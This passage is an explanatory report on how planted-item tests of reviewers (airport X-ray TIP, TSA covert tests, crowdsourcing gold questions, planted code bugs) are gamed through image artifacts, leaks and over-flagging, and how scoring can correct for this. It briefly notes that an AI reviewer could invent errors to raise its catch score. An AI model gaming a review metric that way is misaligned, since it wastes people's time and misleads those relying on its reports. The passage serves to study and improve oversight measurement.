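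The search that should follow gives some protection. But a screener who thinks the bag is safe may pass it on casually, and the colleague who receives it may search it less thoroughly. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens or how many weapons are missed as a result, so the warning rests on plausible reasoning.

Buser and colleagues recommend frequent covert tests, which teach screeners that a bag can contain a real threat even when the software has planted nothing. An airport could also delay the message until after the search, but staff would then have to search bags for guns that existed only on the screen, causing long queues and puzzling many passengers.

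### Making planted threats more realistic

The simplest remedy for familiarity is to replace old images, as Buser and colleagues advise. New images cost money because somebody has to obtain weapons or imitation bombs and X-ray them from several angles. Replacing images could also distort the library if an airport removed too many easy threats. A pistol lying flat is easy to find, but passengers do carry pistols that way, and Becker and colleagues' results suggest that screeners may become less ready for shapes that disappear from the planted set.

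New images do little to reduce artifacts, however. None of the 600 images in the rating study had an average rating that indicated a wrong colour, size, resolution or edge. The faults arose when the software inserted the stored weapon into a passenger's bag, and it can still misplace a new image, for example by putting a pistol inside a shoe.

An airport can avoid bad positions by using complete stored images of bags. Experts can check every image in advance and discard those with artifacts or absurd hiding places, which they can't do when software creates the image at the checkpoint. But stored images don't work at an ordinary cabin checkpoint, because screeners there can see the real bags.

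For cabin baggage, Riz à Porta and colleagues recommend putting more of the threats into real bags of at least medium complexity. Of the planted images in such bags, 6% had an artifact, compared with 24% of all planted images. The software would need to recognise these bags. One method measures clutter by filtering the image for fine detail, and opacity by counting the share of pixels darker than a set threshold. Its developers designed it for one X-ray system, so an airport would have to recalibrate it for its own machines and check the results against screeners' ratings.

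If planted threats never appeared in trays, screeners would soon learn that trays don't affect their score. Riz à Porta and colleagues therefore advise airports to keep planting some there. At the airport they studied, the software put roughly half of the threats among loose items. If that share fell to a fifth, and the fault rates stayed at 65% for those images and 8% for the others, about 19% of planted images would have a fault instead of 34%. Screeners would still have a reason to inspect trays, although a weaker one.

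Harder bags would also lower everyone's score, so the airport would have to reconsider its pass mark, just as it would after introducing harder images.

Newer machines, which show a bag from several angles or as a three-dimensional image, may offer a better solution. Software could use this information to find an empty space where a weapon would fit and the angle at which it would lie. But the inserted weapon would have to look right from every side, and nobody yet knows whether artifacts in these systems will be rarer or just different.

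Whichever method an airport uses, it needs to check whether screeners can still tell that an image is planted. Asking them helps, but a screener who benefits from an artifact has no reason to report it. Cormier and Fobes proposed a check that doesn't depend on screeners' honesty. In their plan, the scanner raised an alarm whenever it found a possible explosive, and the screener then decided whether the bag was safe. The FAA would insert stored images of harmless bags that had set off the alarm, and compare screeners' decisions on them with their decisions on real passengers' harmless bags that had also set it off. If screeners called the inserted bags suspicious more often, something about the insertion was probably making them recognizable.

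Inserting harmless items can also make artifacts less useful for spotting planted threats. If the software sometimes projected a hairdryer or a camera into a bag at the same odd angles as the guns, an odd angle would no longer prove that the object was a threat. A screener who flagged every crooked object would raise false alarms that the system could record. The same method should work for code review if the person who writes the planted bugs also writes harmless changes in the same style. In both cases reviewers would spend more time on fakes, and nobody appears to have tested whether the gain is worth the extra time.

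Covert tests avoid image artifacts, but testers still develop habits. TSA's undated page *Covert Testing* describes officers who adapt until they consistently discover the testers' methods, after which the testers switch to harder ones. This adaptation is useful if officers have learned to find a knife taped inside a laptop, but not if they have learned to recognise the tester or the bag she always carries, because a terrorist will not give them the same clue.

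## When reviewers or managers find out which items are planted

Telling a reviewer that a planted item is coming can spoil even a perfectly realistic test. A screener who knows which passenger has the knife, for example, will search that passenger's bag until she finds it.

Word gets out more easily when more people know in advance. TIP software picks its bags at random, so nobody at the checkpoint knows which one is next. In a covert test, people must build and carry the fake bomb, and the testers notify the airport's security director and the local police, partly for their own safety. A computer chooses which gold questions each worker sees, but many workers see the same ones and can compare notes.

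### Who gains from a leak

Advance warning of a covert test spares an American screener the compulsory retraining that follows a failure. It also makes her supervisor look better when headquarters compares airports. A private screening company gains if its fee or contract renewal depends on results. TSA headquarters also had a stake in the results. GAO reported in 2019 that TSA sent the detection rates from airports' own covert tests to the White House budget office every quarter as a measure of performance.

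People also leak tests for reasons that have little to do with scores. In the cases below, managers said they wanted to contain security breaches or warn colleagues about possible impostors. Tests can therefore leak even if nobody's pay depends on the results.

### When outsiders repeated the airports' own tests

In TSA's main covert testing programme, which began in 2007, airports largely tested themselves, and local officials recruited the testers. Headquarters became suspicious because some airports had much higher detection rates than others on the same tests.

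In 2015 TSA hired a contractor to run the same kind of test at 40 airports. At most of these airports, the contractor's results differed from the local results, and screeners did worse when the contractor ran the test. TSA concluded that the earlier pass rates had probably overstated screeners' performance.

Officials told GAO they feared that airports were failing to keep the tests secret, and that the contractor's early results seemed to confirm this. At 7 of the 10 airports GAO contacted, officials had trouble finding testers whom the screeners wouldn't recognise. One airport relied on state and local government employees and customs officers. A smaller one used new recruits, members of the National Guard, and staff from the FAA and the FBI. Screeners at a small airport may know many of these people by sight, so they may recognise a tester even when no one intends to cheat.

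TSA briefed the airports' security directors on the findings and kept the contractor on for another six months. The gap then narrowed, which officials credited to better communication with the directors. It may have narrowed because local tests became more secret, or because airports learned to spot the contractor's testers. TSA classifies the scores, so the public can't know how large the gap was or how much it narrowed.

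Someone with access to both scores could estimate how many tests had leaked. Suppose screeners find a share *a* of the items when they have no warning, and always find the item when they have one. If a share *L* of the local tests leak, then

local detection rate = a + L(1 − a), so L = (local rate − a) / (1 − a).

If screeners catch 60% of the items planted by outside testers and 80% of those planted by local testers, the estimated share of local tests that leaked, L, is (0.8 − 0.6)/(1 − 0.6), or half. The true share would be higher if warned screeners still miss some items, and lower if the local tests were easier.

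### Why the gap persisted

In 2016 TSA replaced the programme with one that included a permanent check on airports' results. Airports still tested themselves, and teams from headquarters visited to repeat some of the same tests. TSA set a secret limit on how far the two detection rates could differ before it doubted the local results.

GAO compared the rates using about 15,600 tests from October 2016 to March 2018. For checked baggage, the difference stayed within TSA's limit. For items carried through the checkpoint, in a bag or on the body, the headquarters teams recorded lower detection rates in all three half-years. The difference exceeded the limit each time, though it had generally shrunk by the last half-year.

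This pattern could arise because screeners recognize the testers. Checkpoint screeners see the tester, whereas checked-baggage screeners usually see only the suitcase.

GAO's staff also watched some of the tests. At one airport, the official in charge of local testing stood at the checkpoint during a test, and GAO learned that this was routine. At another, a screener said that she and her colleagues often knew about a test because officials used the same bag every time. Screeners passed every local test that GAO watched but failed many of those run by headquarters teams. GAO observed only 22 tests in total, so these results illustrate the problem but can't show how large it is.

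Leaks may not explain the whole gap. About 80 local teams packed their own bags and built their own fake bombs, buying many of the parts themselves. TSA officials said that such variations could make an item easier or harder to find. A local team that hid its items poorly could have produced high scores without any leak.

From the 2018 fiscal year, TSA's annual appraisals of security directors included whether they kept the local rate within the set distance of the headquarters rate. This gave directors a reason to run honest local tests. But because they received notice before the headquarters team began its tests, they could also meet the target by warning screeners. Nothing published suggests that any director gave such a warning, but an employer who judges managers on a gap like this should make sure they can't influence both numbers.

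The gap at a single airport is also a noisy measure. If each team runs 25 tests and screeners' true detection rate is 80% in both sets, the difference between the two measured rates has a standard deviation of 11 percentage points, so a director could look honest or dishonest by chance.

TSA later reviewed the programme and found neither the headquarters results nor the local ones reliable enough for national analysis. It stopped using headquarters tests as a check in December 2018. In March 2020, according to GAO, it introduced Index Testing, which uses detailed protocols at selected airports to track detection rates for particular items over time.

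### San Francisco, 2003 to 2005

At San Francisco International Airport, officials helped screeners identify the testers. A private company, Covenant Aviation Security, ran the checkpoints under TSA's supervision. The fullest account is *Review of Allegations Regarding San Francisco International Airport* (2006), by the Office of Inspector General at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), TSA's parent department. The office also runs its own covert tests.

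In February 2003 a security breach forced the airport to evacuate its largest terminal, which affected more than 40 flights and cost an estimated $800,000. Later that month ABC News ran its own unauthorised tests. TSA's deputy director at the airport then made it a practice to tell checkpoint supervisors, through the camera control room, whenever covert testing began. TSA managers said they wanted the control room to be able to react to a breach at once.

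Between August 2003 and May 2004, control room staff went much further, following testers through the airport on camera and on foot and telling the checkpoints where the testers were and what they looked like. The inspector general's chronology lists four rounds of federal testing in those months.

The inquiry confirmed that this happened but did not settle who was responsible. TSA's local managers denied telling Covenant's staff to broadcast descriptions, and said that if anyone had done so, it was Covenant's employees acting alone. Covenant's staff provided evidence that a local TSA manager gave the spoken orders. The inspector general's auditors referred the question of TSA's involvement to the office's investigators.

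The descriptions stopped in May 2004, when a Covenant employee in the control room refused to give them and urged the company's managers to step in. Covenant ordered its staff to stop and got TSA to agree to do the same. Until January 2005, however, checkpoint supervisors still heard when tests had begun. Under the protocol that followed, TSA still informed the control room, but the control room could no longer tell the checkpoints.

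The inspector general published no estimate of how much the warnings raised San Francisco's scores. In *Statement of Clark Kent Ervin Before the House Homeland Security Committee*, Ervin (2007), a former inspector general of the department, cited press reports that screeners had failed 20% of TSA's covert tests at San Francisco, 60% at Chicago O'Hare and 75% at Los Angeles. He suggested tip-offs as one possible explanation for San Francisco's lower failure rate, and cautioned against crediting private management, since his office had found no appreciable difference between private and federal screeners. But he didn't say when the tests took place. The known warnings at San Francisco had ended by January 2005, so they can't explain the result of any later test.

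### The email of April 2006

Ervin spoke at a congressional hearing on 14 November 2007 that concerned a different warning. In late April 2006, teams from the inspector general's office were testing security at 14 airports. They had finished at Charleston and Savannah and were working in Jacksonville when airline security staff began circulating a warning. It reached TSA headquarters through the security director at Minneapolis–St Paul.

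On the afternoon of 28 April, a TSA communications office sent the text to about 388 staff around the country under the heading "Notice of Possible Security Test". The notice said that the testers altered the dates on boarding passes and tried to put bombs on aircraft. It also described a couple and said the woman's identity card showed someone of a different ethnicity.

At the hearing, TSA's head, Hawley, said there had been "no tip off and no cheating". He said the sender hadn't known about the inspector general's tests, and that the head of security operations had the message recalled within 13 minutes. According to AviationPros' *TSA*, he explained that staff feared terrorists might be posing as transport officials.

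Government Executive's *TSA chief denies screeners tipped to security testing* (2007) reports that members of both parties challenged Hawley. The Democrat Al Green insisted that "the cover was blown", while the Republican Dan Lungren questioned Hawley's interpretation and wanted to see the inspector general's conclusion.

That conclusion came in the DHS Office of Inspector General's *Investigation Concerning TSA's Compromise of Covert Testing Methods* (2009). The investigators confirmed that the head of security operations hadn't approved the message and had recalled it within 14 minutes. But at least 187 people read it, and four recipients worked at three airports still due for testing. Several senior officials knew what had happened, but none told the inspector general, whose teams had 11 airports left to test.

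TSA strongly disagreed that it had compromised anything, pointing out that airport police had spread the news first and that the tests covered airports, not TSA's own operations. The inspector general answered that the tests also covered screeners' work, and that TSA had no excuse for sending the warning to a wider audience. The investigators also did not accept the explanation about impostors, because officials who believed it would have alerted the FBI, the air marshals or TSA's own intelligence staff, and TSA officials had alerted none of them.

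The evidence that officials failed to report the leak is stronger than the evidence that anyone planned to cheat. The missing alerts are good evidence that officials came to understand what the message was, but weaker evidence of what the duty officer thought when he sent it. The inspector general wasn't a neutral party, because he was judging interference with his own office's tests. His published report gives no evidence that a screener received the warning or that it changed a result. Ervin told the committee he had heard that the results were dismal despite the email.

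After the message went out, TSA could have limited the damage by telling the testers, who could have changed their disguises and methods for the remaining airports. An organisation that plants items should therefore make it easy and safe for anyone to report a leak, including those who caused it.

A third case, at Jackson, Mississippi, is harder to assess. Picayune Item's *Report says Jackson TSA employees cheated on inspections* (2007) described a leaked letter in which the inspector general told Hawley that screeners and managers there had known about undercover tests in advance. The inspector general couldn't say for certain where the information came from, but it had reached local staff at all levels.

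The public version of the later review, the DHS Office of Inspector General's *TSA's Management of Aviation Security Activities at Jackson-Evers International* (2008), omits the findings on this point. It says that, given TSA's size, the problems it found aren't necessarily widespread. Bennie Thompson, who chaired the House committee, complained in SecurityInfoWatch's *Lawmaker wants more info on TSA's covert testing* (2008) that everything of substance was classified.

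### Separating the testers from the people they judge

The obvious remedy is to take testing away from anyone who benefits from the result. In July 2018 TSA began moving its covert tests from the office that runs screening to a separate inspection office. GAO watched that office at work and described several ways in which it keeps a test secret:

- Testers don't return to an airport within a set period, because some had gone to the same airports so often that screeners might recognise them.
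- The airport's security director hears about a test only immediately before it starts.
- Teams test several checkpoints at the same moment and then leave, because news spreads through an airport after the first test.
- Staff at headquarters prepare the fake threats and conceal them in the same way each time, and every tester has a detailed story about the purpose of the trip.

Telling even one senior manager about a test in advance can still lead to a leak. After the 2006 leak, the inspector general decided to keep warning security directors before tests, as a courtesy and to avoid disrupting the airport. Yet at San Francisco the warnings had passed through local management. It would be safer to tell only someone with no stake in the score, such as a police commander, and to record who knew and when.

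An employer can also check the results for signs of a leak. If screeners miss the first planted item of the day and catch nearly all the later ones, word has probably spread. To make this check possible, the testers need to record the time of each test and vary the order of easy and hard items.

Separate testers cost more, and somebody still has to act on what they find. CBS News' *A security warning, buried* reported that the inspector general's undercover tests had revealed serious weaknesses at checkpoints nationwide, and that TSA hadn't responded five months later.

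A software team faces the same problem on a smaller scale. If a reviewer's teammate writes the planted bugs, a casual remark can reveal them. Someone from another team could write them instead, and the reviewer's manager doesn't need to know where they are until the reviews have been scored.

### Workers who share gold questions

Paid labellers can work out which questions are planted without help from a manager. Hettiachchi and colleagues note that a small pool of gold questions causes problems when they recur and workers flag them. *Quality Control in Crowdsourcing*, a survey by Daniel, Kucherbaev and colleagues (2018), describes labelling platforms as poorly protected against such behaviour and lists the absence of collusion as one mark of a good group of workers.

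Workers can recognize gold questions because the company reuses them. Getting a reliable answer from an expert costs money, so the company shows each gold question to many workers, while it needs only a few answers to each ordinary question. Workers who keep a shared list can identify the gold questions by counting how often each question comes up.

An invented example shows how much the size of the pool matters. A company hires 100 people to answer 100 questions each, including 20 gold questions drawn at random from its pool. Each ordinary question goes to exactly three people, so any question that four members of a group have seen must be gold. The table gives the share of the pool that a group can identify with certainty. The last column gives this share when the company reveals each gold question after the worker answers it, as in the visible gold experiment.

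| Gold questions in the pool | 10 workers who count repeats | 30 workers who count repeats | All 100 workers who count repeats | 10 workers who learn which questions were gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 62% | over 99% | over 99% | 99% |
| 200 | 1% | 35% | 99% | 65% |
| 500 | under 0.1% | 3% | 57% | 34% |

A small group can expose most of a small pool. If ten workers find gold questions in a pool of 50 by counting repeats and share their list with a newcomer, she will score about 81% on the gold questions even if she answers only half of the unlisted ones correctly. An artifact on 62% of the planted items would have the same effect on her score. A larger pool protects the company well against small groups but much less well against a list that everybody shares.

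Feedback makes sharing much easier because workers no longer need to count. A company that gives feedback should therefore expect to replace its gold questions more often.

The most direct defence is to retire a gold question once it has appeared as often as an ordinary one. In the example, the company would need 667 gold questions for its 2,667 ordinary ones. In general, if one task in five is a gold question, experts have to answer a fifth of all the different questions. If the company reduces the rate to one task in twenty, 167 gold questions are enough, but each worker's score then depends on only five answers and much more on luck.

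Hettiachchi and colleagues describe two other ways to get known answers that could help here. Software can generate a large pool of gold questions cheaply, though questions from the same program may share a pattern that workers learn to recognise. Or experts can check a selection of answers after the workers have submitted them. Workers then have no list to share, because nobody has chosen the test questions yet. But the company has to pay experts again for every batch, and workers wait longer to find out how they did.

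## When reviewers flag too much

A reviewer who can't recognise planted items, and hears nothing about them in advance, can still raise her catch rate by flagging more of everything. Hofer and Schwaninger, in *Reliable and Valid Measures of Threat Detection Performance in X-ray Screening*, point out that a candidate in an X-ray test could get a high hit rate by rejecting most of the bags. A screener who rejected every bag would score 100%, because false alarms don't affect the catch rate.

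### Where a reviewer draws the line

Psychologists describe this choice with signal detection theory. In its simplest version, the screener forms an impression of how suspicious each bag looks. Impressions of harmless bags vary around 0, and impressions of bags with a threat vary around a higher value, d′, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. d′ measures how well she can tell the two kinds of bag apart. At d′ = 2, the average bag with a threat looks more suspicious than about 98% of harmless bags.

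Some harmless bags look as suspicious as some bags that contain threats, so a baggage screener can't avoid every mistake. She picks a threshold and flags every bag that looks more suspicious than that. If she lowers the threshold, she catches more threats but also flags more harmless bags.

The best threshold depends on what she stands to gain and lose. Suppose a share p of bags contain a planted threat, a catch is worth V to her, and a false alarm costs her C. (Real threats are too rare to affect the sum.) The likelihood ratio, L, is how many times more likely her impression would be if the bag held a threat than if it were harmless. The odds that the bag holds a planted threat are then L × p/(1−p), and flagging pays if these odds multiplied by V are greater than C. She should therefore flag whenever

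L > [(1−p)/p] × [C/V].

The next table applies this rule to a screener with d′ = 2 at an airport that plants threats in 3% of bags.

| Cost of a false alarm to her | Threshold (likelihood ratio) | Catch rate | Harmless bags she flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the value of a catch | 32 | 23% | 0.3% |
| A tenth of a catch | 3.2 | 66% | 5.6% |
| A hundredth of a catch | 0.32 | 94% | 33% |
| Nothing | 0 | 100% | 100% |

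Her ability is the same in every row. An employer who saw only the catch rate would think she had improved greatly between the second row and the third, but only her tolerance for false alarms changed.

The catch rate can also rank reviewers in the wrong order. A more able screener with d′ = 2.5, who would accept up to ten false alarms for one more catch, would catch 78% of planted threats and flag 4% of harmless bags. Her catch rate would be 16 points below that of the less able screener in the third row.

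Planting more items has a similar effect, because p is in the formula too. If a false alarm counts a tenth as much as a catch, the screener with d′ = 2 would catch 44% of threats at an airport that plants them in 1% of bags, and 71% at one that plants them in 4%. Real screeners probably adjust in this direction, though they may adjust less. In *The Limits of Visual Inspection*, the security writer Schneier (2010) reproduces the abstract of a simulated baggage search study by Wolfe and Van Wert. Observers raised more false alarms when 98% of bags held a target. When the researchers varied the share of targets over 1,000 trials, the observers' thresholds changed with it, but their d′ did not. Airports that plant at different rates should allow for this when they compare catch rates.

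### What happened when people earned points for hits

*The Impact of Performance Incentives During Training on Transfer of Learning* (Brennan, Madhavan and colleagues, a 2009 conference paper) and *The Role of Incentive Framing on Training and Transfer of Learning* (Madhavan, Lacson and colleagues, 2011) both tested the effect of rewards on a simulated baggage search. They appear to describe the same experiment, because the rates in the first give almost exactly the d′ values in the second, so they should count as one piece of evidence.

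The participants were students and other local people. On the first day they searched 360 X-ray images of bags, a fifth of which contained a target such as a metal tool or a piece of sharp glass. They had a few seconds for each bag and had to click on the target if they saw one. Every group received feedback after each bag. Four of the five groups also saw pictures of the items to look for before each set of 30 bags, while the fifth had to work out the targets from the feedback. On the second day, everyone searched 180 bags containing targets they had never seen.

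The groups differed in the points they could win or lose, and participants were told that more points would mean a bigger bonus. Participants in the first three groups below earned one point for each harmless bag they passed.

| Group | Hit | Miss | False alarm | d′, familiar targets | New targets caught | Harmless bags flagged on day two | d′, new targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded for hits | +350 | −50 | −24 | 0.75 | 61% | 60% | 0.05 |
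| Penalised for misses | +50 | −350 | −24 | 1.14 | 56% | 27% | 0.76 |
| Equal points | +1 | −1 | −1 | 1.32 | 51% | 20% | 0.87 |
| No points | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.53 | 48% | 23% | 0.69 |
| No points, no pictures of targets | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.98 | 66% | 12% | 1.67 |

With familiar targets, the two groups with the most to gain from catching a target caught the most, but the group rewarded for hits also raised the most false alarms. With new targets, that group flagged three-fifths of the harmless bags. Its members had got into the habit of saying "yes", and they kept doing so on a day when the experimenters awarded no points and just asked them to use their training to get the best score they could.

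The threshold formula doesn't fully explain this. In both of the first two groups, a miss scored 400 points less than a hit, and a false alarm scored 25 less than a correct pass. With targets in a fifth of the bags, both groups should have set their threshold for flagging at a likelihood ratio of 4 × 25/400, or 0.25. Yet the group rewarded for hits flagged more than twice as many harmless bags as the group penalised for misses. This was a mistake under its own scoring rule, because in every 100 bags it gained 400 points by catching one more target but lost about 660 by raising about 26 more false alarms.

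Madhavan and colleagues conclude that penalizing misses works better than rewarding hits, because people try harder to avoid a loss and become choosier about what they flag. If that holds for professionals, a bonus for high catch rates would cause more over-flagging than retraining reviewers who fall below a pass mark.

The experiment was small, with about 15 people in each group, and the bonus was at most a few dollars. False alarm rates also varied widely among the people rewarded for hits. If a bag contained a target and someone clicked on the wrong object, that counted as a miss. The d′ values therefore understate how often people sensed that something was wrong, probably most in the group that clicked most freely, so that group's d′ of 0.05 doesn't mean its members were guessing.

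People who had never seen pictures of what to look for did best on new targets. The researchers suggest that these people formed a broader idea of a dangerous object, while the others had learned a short list. This fits Becker and colleagues' finding that practice on one planted target didn't help people find a different one.

### How professional screeners responded to a stricter instruction

The participants in that experiment were amateurs, but certified screeners also catch more when they flag more. In an experiment from *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* (Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger, 2019), 31 certified screeners inspected 128 images, half of which contained a prohibited item. For half of the images, they worked as they would at a checkpoint. For the other half, they had to examine every object and clear the bag only if they could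 recognise each one as harmless.

Ten of the screeners hardly changed how often they flagged, and the researchers left them out. The other 21 changed as follows.

| | Working normally | Clearing only what they recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Items familiar from training, caught | 79% | 90% |
| New items, caught | 58% | 71% |
| Harmless bags flagged | 9% | 25% |
| Average time to clear a harmless bag correctly | 6.8 seconds | 11.2 seconds |

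Eye tracking showed that the screeners were no more likely to look at the prohibited item under the stricter instruction. They looked at the same places but decided differently about what they saw, which is how the threshold model represents over-flagging.

In the invented example of 1,000 bags, 29 of which contain a planted threat, the 11-point rise in the catch rate would add about three catches, and the 16-point rise in false alarms would add about 155 needless searches. A screener whose bonus depends only on catches gains from the extra catches and loses nothing from the needless searches except the extra seconds she spends on each bag.

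### More flags also find more real threats

An airport arguably should welcome over-flagging. Under the stricter instruction, screeners caught 71% of the items they had never seen, up from 58%, and an attacker's bomb is likely to be one they have never seen. Looking for artifacts, by contrast, raises the score without improving real detection. An airport may also want more flags when an attack becomes more likely. Hofer and Schwaninger remark, without giving data, that many screeners rejected bags at the slightest doubt on the day after the attacks of September 11, 2001, which would have been a sensible response to what they knew.

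The harm from over-flagging comes from what happens after the flag, and part of it is the extra work. If a screener inspects five bags a minute and each hand search takes two minutes, raising her false alarm rate from 5.6% to 33% adds about 53 minutes of searching for every 20 minutes she spends at the screen. The checkpoint would need nearly three more people to keep up, or passengers would have to wait.

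The people who search the bags may also stop expecting to find anything. Peter Neffenger, then the head of TSA, said in written evidence to Congress (*Statement of Peter Neffenger*, 2015) that its officers had screened nearly 2 billion bags in the 2014 fiscal year and stopped over 180,000 prohibited items, including more than 2,200 firearms, or roughly one item for every 11,000 bags. Suppose that one bag in 10,000 holds a real prohibited item, which allows for some that officers missed. A colleague searching the bags flagged by the screener in the second row of the threshold table would then open about 850 harmless bags for each real item that reached her, and about 3,500 with the screener in the third row. The planted threats don't help her stay alert, because the software removes them before anyone opens the bag.

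People miss more targets when targets are rarer, so the colleague may well search less carefully. The checkpoint stops an item only if the screener flags it and the search then finds it. If the screener flags 94% of these items instead of 66%, the checkpoint stops more of them only if the search's success rate stays above about 70% of its earlier level (0.66/0.94). No one seems to have measured how much less carefully people search as false alarms increase, so it is unclear how often over-flagging would reduce detection. The same risk arises when programmers receive dozens of comments from a code reviewer and learn that most are wrong.

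### Why airports often can't see it

An airport that wanted to check for over-flagging would need to know how many harmless bags each screener flags, and the usual records don't show this. Buser and colleagues, who compared planted threats with covert tests at one airport, could obtain only total counts of the other bags that screeners had rejected. Many of those bags weren't false alarms, because the passenger had packed too much liquid or left a laptop inside. A screener who enforces the liquids rule strictly could therefore have the same total as one who flags many harmless bags.

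Records at other airports were better but still had gaps. In one study, described next, researchers knew whether a screener had rejected each bag but not what the search had found. In Hofer and Schwaninger's study of cabin baggage, the system didn't record the bags that screeners had passed, so the researchers estimated their number from the rate at which the software planted threats. These gaps explain why studies of TIP nearly always report catch rates alone. We therefore can't infer much about how common over-flagging is at airports from the lack of published evidence of it.

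### Which way the queue pushes

A false alarm causes trouble for a screener at a busy checkpoint, even if it never affects her score. The line stops, passengers complain and her colleagues have another bag to search. This gives her a reason to flag less, and the field evidence suggests that it often outweighs any reason to flag more.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023), in *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, let 22 screeners inspect bags for up to an hour at a time over four months, while 19 others kept to the usual 20 minutes. As a session went on, the first group decided faster and rejected fewer bags. Their catch rate held steady when the number of bags to inspect per minute was low or average, but fell when it was high. Buser and colleagues also summarise an earlier airport study by Meuter and Lacherez, in which screeners who inspected more than 5.4 images a minute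 caught 94% of planted threats at first, 92% after 20 minutes and 87% after 30.

Working away from passengers seems to help screeners a little. Latscha, Schwaninger and colleagues (2024) analysed the decisions of 1,482 screeners on 642,035 planted threats at a European airport in *Performance of X-ray baggage screeners in different work environments*. The same people worked sometimes beside the conveyor belt and sometimes in a quiet room elsewhere. In the quiet room they took longer, and their odds of catching a planted threat were about 11% higher. This difference was small compared with the differences between individual screeners, and it can't be attributed to queues alone, because the room was also less noisy. Here too, false alarm rates were unavailable.

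The American evidence comes from management. After undercover testers exposed serious failures in 2015, Neffenger told Congress that TSA had judged its managers too much on waiting times, which created pressure to clear passengers quickly, "at the risk of not diligently resolving alarms". He was describing the whole checkpoint, including body scanners and pat-downs, and he was explaining an embarrassing result. But an agency head has little reason to invent a fault in the agency's own targets. TSA responded by adding measures of security to managers' scorecards alongside those of speed.

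This evidence doesn't show what would happen if screeners earned a bonus for their catch rate, as they do at some airports. It does suggest that screeners at a typical checkpoint under pressure flag too little, so some extra reward for catches might bring them closer to the right threshold. But nothing limits flagging where no queue forms. A code reviewer can add another doubtful comment in seconds that the programmer then spends an hour on, and an AI reviewer can invent errors with even less effort.

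### Putting a price on false alarms

An employer can remove the reward for over-flagging by subtracting false alarms from the score:

score = catch rate − w × false alarm rate.

The weight w sets the reviewer's threshold. Each time she lowers the threshold slightly, her catch rate rises L times as much as her false alarm rate, where L is the likelihood ratio at the threshold. Lowering it therefore raises her score until L falls to w, and a reviewer who wants the highest score will stop there.

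The employer can choose w from the number of needless searches it can handle, without deciding what catching a bomb is worth. If an airport can search 10% of harmless bags, that corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 1.76 for a screener with d′ = 2, so w should be 1.76. The table shows how this would change the scores of the screeners described earlier.

| Screener | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Score with w = 1.76 |
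|---|---|---|---|
| d′ = 2, flags everything | 100% | 100% | −76 |
| d′ = 2, flags very freely | 94% | 33% | 36 |
| d′ = 2, flags sparingly | 66% | 5.6% | 56 |
| d′ = 2, flags as the airport wants | 76% | 10% | 59 |
| d′ = 2.5, flags sparingly | 78% | 4% | 71 |

The most able screener now ranks first, and the one who flags everything ranks last. Rahman's contract for monitors includes a similar charge, because it also pays for correctly reporting that nothing is wrong. This amounts to w = 1, where a reviewer with d′ = 2 would catch 84% of planted items and flag 16% of harmless ones.

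To use such a score, the employer needs items it knows to be clean. Hold-baggage systems can supply stored images of harmless bags, and a labelling company or a software team can use work that experts have checked. The clean items must look like ordinary work and really be clean. If the experts overlooked a bug in a piece of approved code, a reviewer who finds it will lose points, so reviewers need a way to contest findings that are counted as false alarms.

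Hofer and Schwaninger propose that staff at a cabin checkpoint, where screeners can see the real bags, separately record each real threat found in a search. The airport would add these to the screener's catches and count her other flags as false alarms. For the invented screener who flagged 40 bags without planted threats, 3 of them correctly, the false alarm rate would be 37 out of about 968, or 3.8%. Staff would also need a separate category for liquids and laptops, or enforcing the rules would raise her false alarm rate. The method relies on honest and careful searches, since a colleague could falsely record a find as a favour to her, or miss a real knife and so cause a correct flag to be counted as a false alarm.

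Some researchers prefer a score that measures ability independently of the threshold. Hofer and Schwaninger recommended that certification tests and TIP report d′ and a related measure, A′, rather than the hit rate alone. The usual formula is d′ = z(H) − z(F), where H is the hit rate, F is the false alarm rate, and z converts a percentage into standard deviations on a normal curve.

But d′ can penalise caution. When Sterchi and colleagues told screeners to flag more freely, d′ fell from 2.25 to 2.01 for familiar items and from 1.63 to 1.27 for new ones, although the screeners were the same people. The simple model assumes that bags with threats vary in suspiciousness no more than harmless ones do. In practice they vary more, probably because some threats are much easier to see than others. Sterchi and colleagues therefore recommend also calculating

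dₐ = √(2/(1 + s²)) × [z(H) − s × z(F)],

where s is the spread for harmless bags divided by the spread for bags with threats, which they estimate at about 0.5 in X-ray screening. With s set at 0.6, dₐ did not change significantly under the stricter instruction. By this measure the students rewarded for hits still did worst on new targets, so their poor result wasn't just a fault of d′.

An ability score suits certification, where the employer wants to know who can tell threats from harmless items. But it gives the reviewer no reason to prefer one threshold for flagging over another, so an employer who cares how many bags are searched by hand also needs the penalty for false alarms.

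Penalizing false alarms also makes the score noisier. With 100 planted items, a catch rate of 76% has a standard error of about 4 points. If the score subtracts 1.76 times the false alarm rate, and that rate is 10% on 100 clean items, the score's standard error rises to about 7 points. With 400 clean items, it is about 5 points. Clean items usually cost less to prepare than planted ones, so an employer can use several times as many.

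Setting too high a penalty for flagging harmless bags would do more damage than a few false alarms. At w = 10, the screener with d′ = 2 would flag fewer than 2% of harmless bags but catch only 44% of threats. A busy queue already gives screeners a reason to let bags through, so an airport should measure how often its screeners flag harmless bags before it adds any penalty.

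## Checking whether the score still tracks detection of real errors

Better searching can raise the catch rate, but so can artifacts, leaks and extra flags. An employer who looks only at the catch rate can't tell which of these caused a rise. To find out, the employer needs an independent measure of detection that other people make with different items and that nobody uses to judge reviewers.

Education researchers call this an audit test. Ho and Polikoff (2025) explain in *Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education* that the aim is to find out how conclusions about pupils' progress would differ if they came from a lower-stakes test of the same subject. An employer can check its conclusions about reviewers in the same way.

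### Setting up the check

1. Write the rules before testing begins, including which results will not count. According to GAO, TSA's inspection office does this so that nobody can drop awkward results later. For example, it excludes a result if the screener has faced the same item before.
2. Choose errors that would do serious harm. TSA's 2016 risk assessment described 20 attacks through the lanes for pre-approved, low-risk passengers. GAO found that only one of the 30 scenarios in the next year's airport-run testing programme used such a lane.
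3. Have people from outside the site make the items and carry out the tests, at times and places drawn at random.
4. Keep the results out of everyone's appraisal, including the managers'.
5. Repeat the same tests, built to the same specification, in each later period.

American airports can't fully carry out the fourth step, because the law requires a screener who fails a covert test to retrain before resuming the duty she was tested on. They can still keep the result out of her rating and her director's rating.

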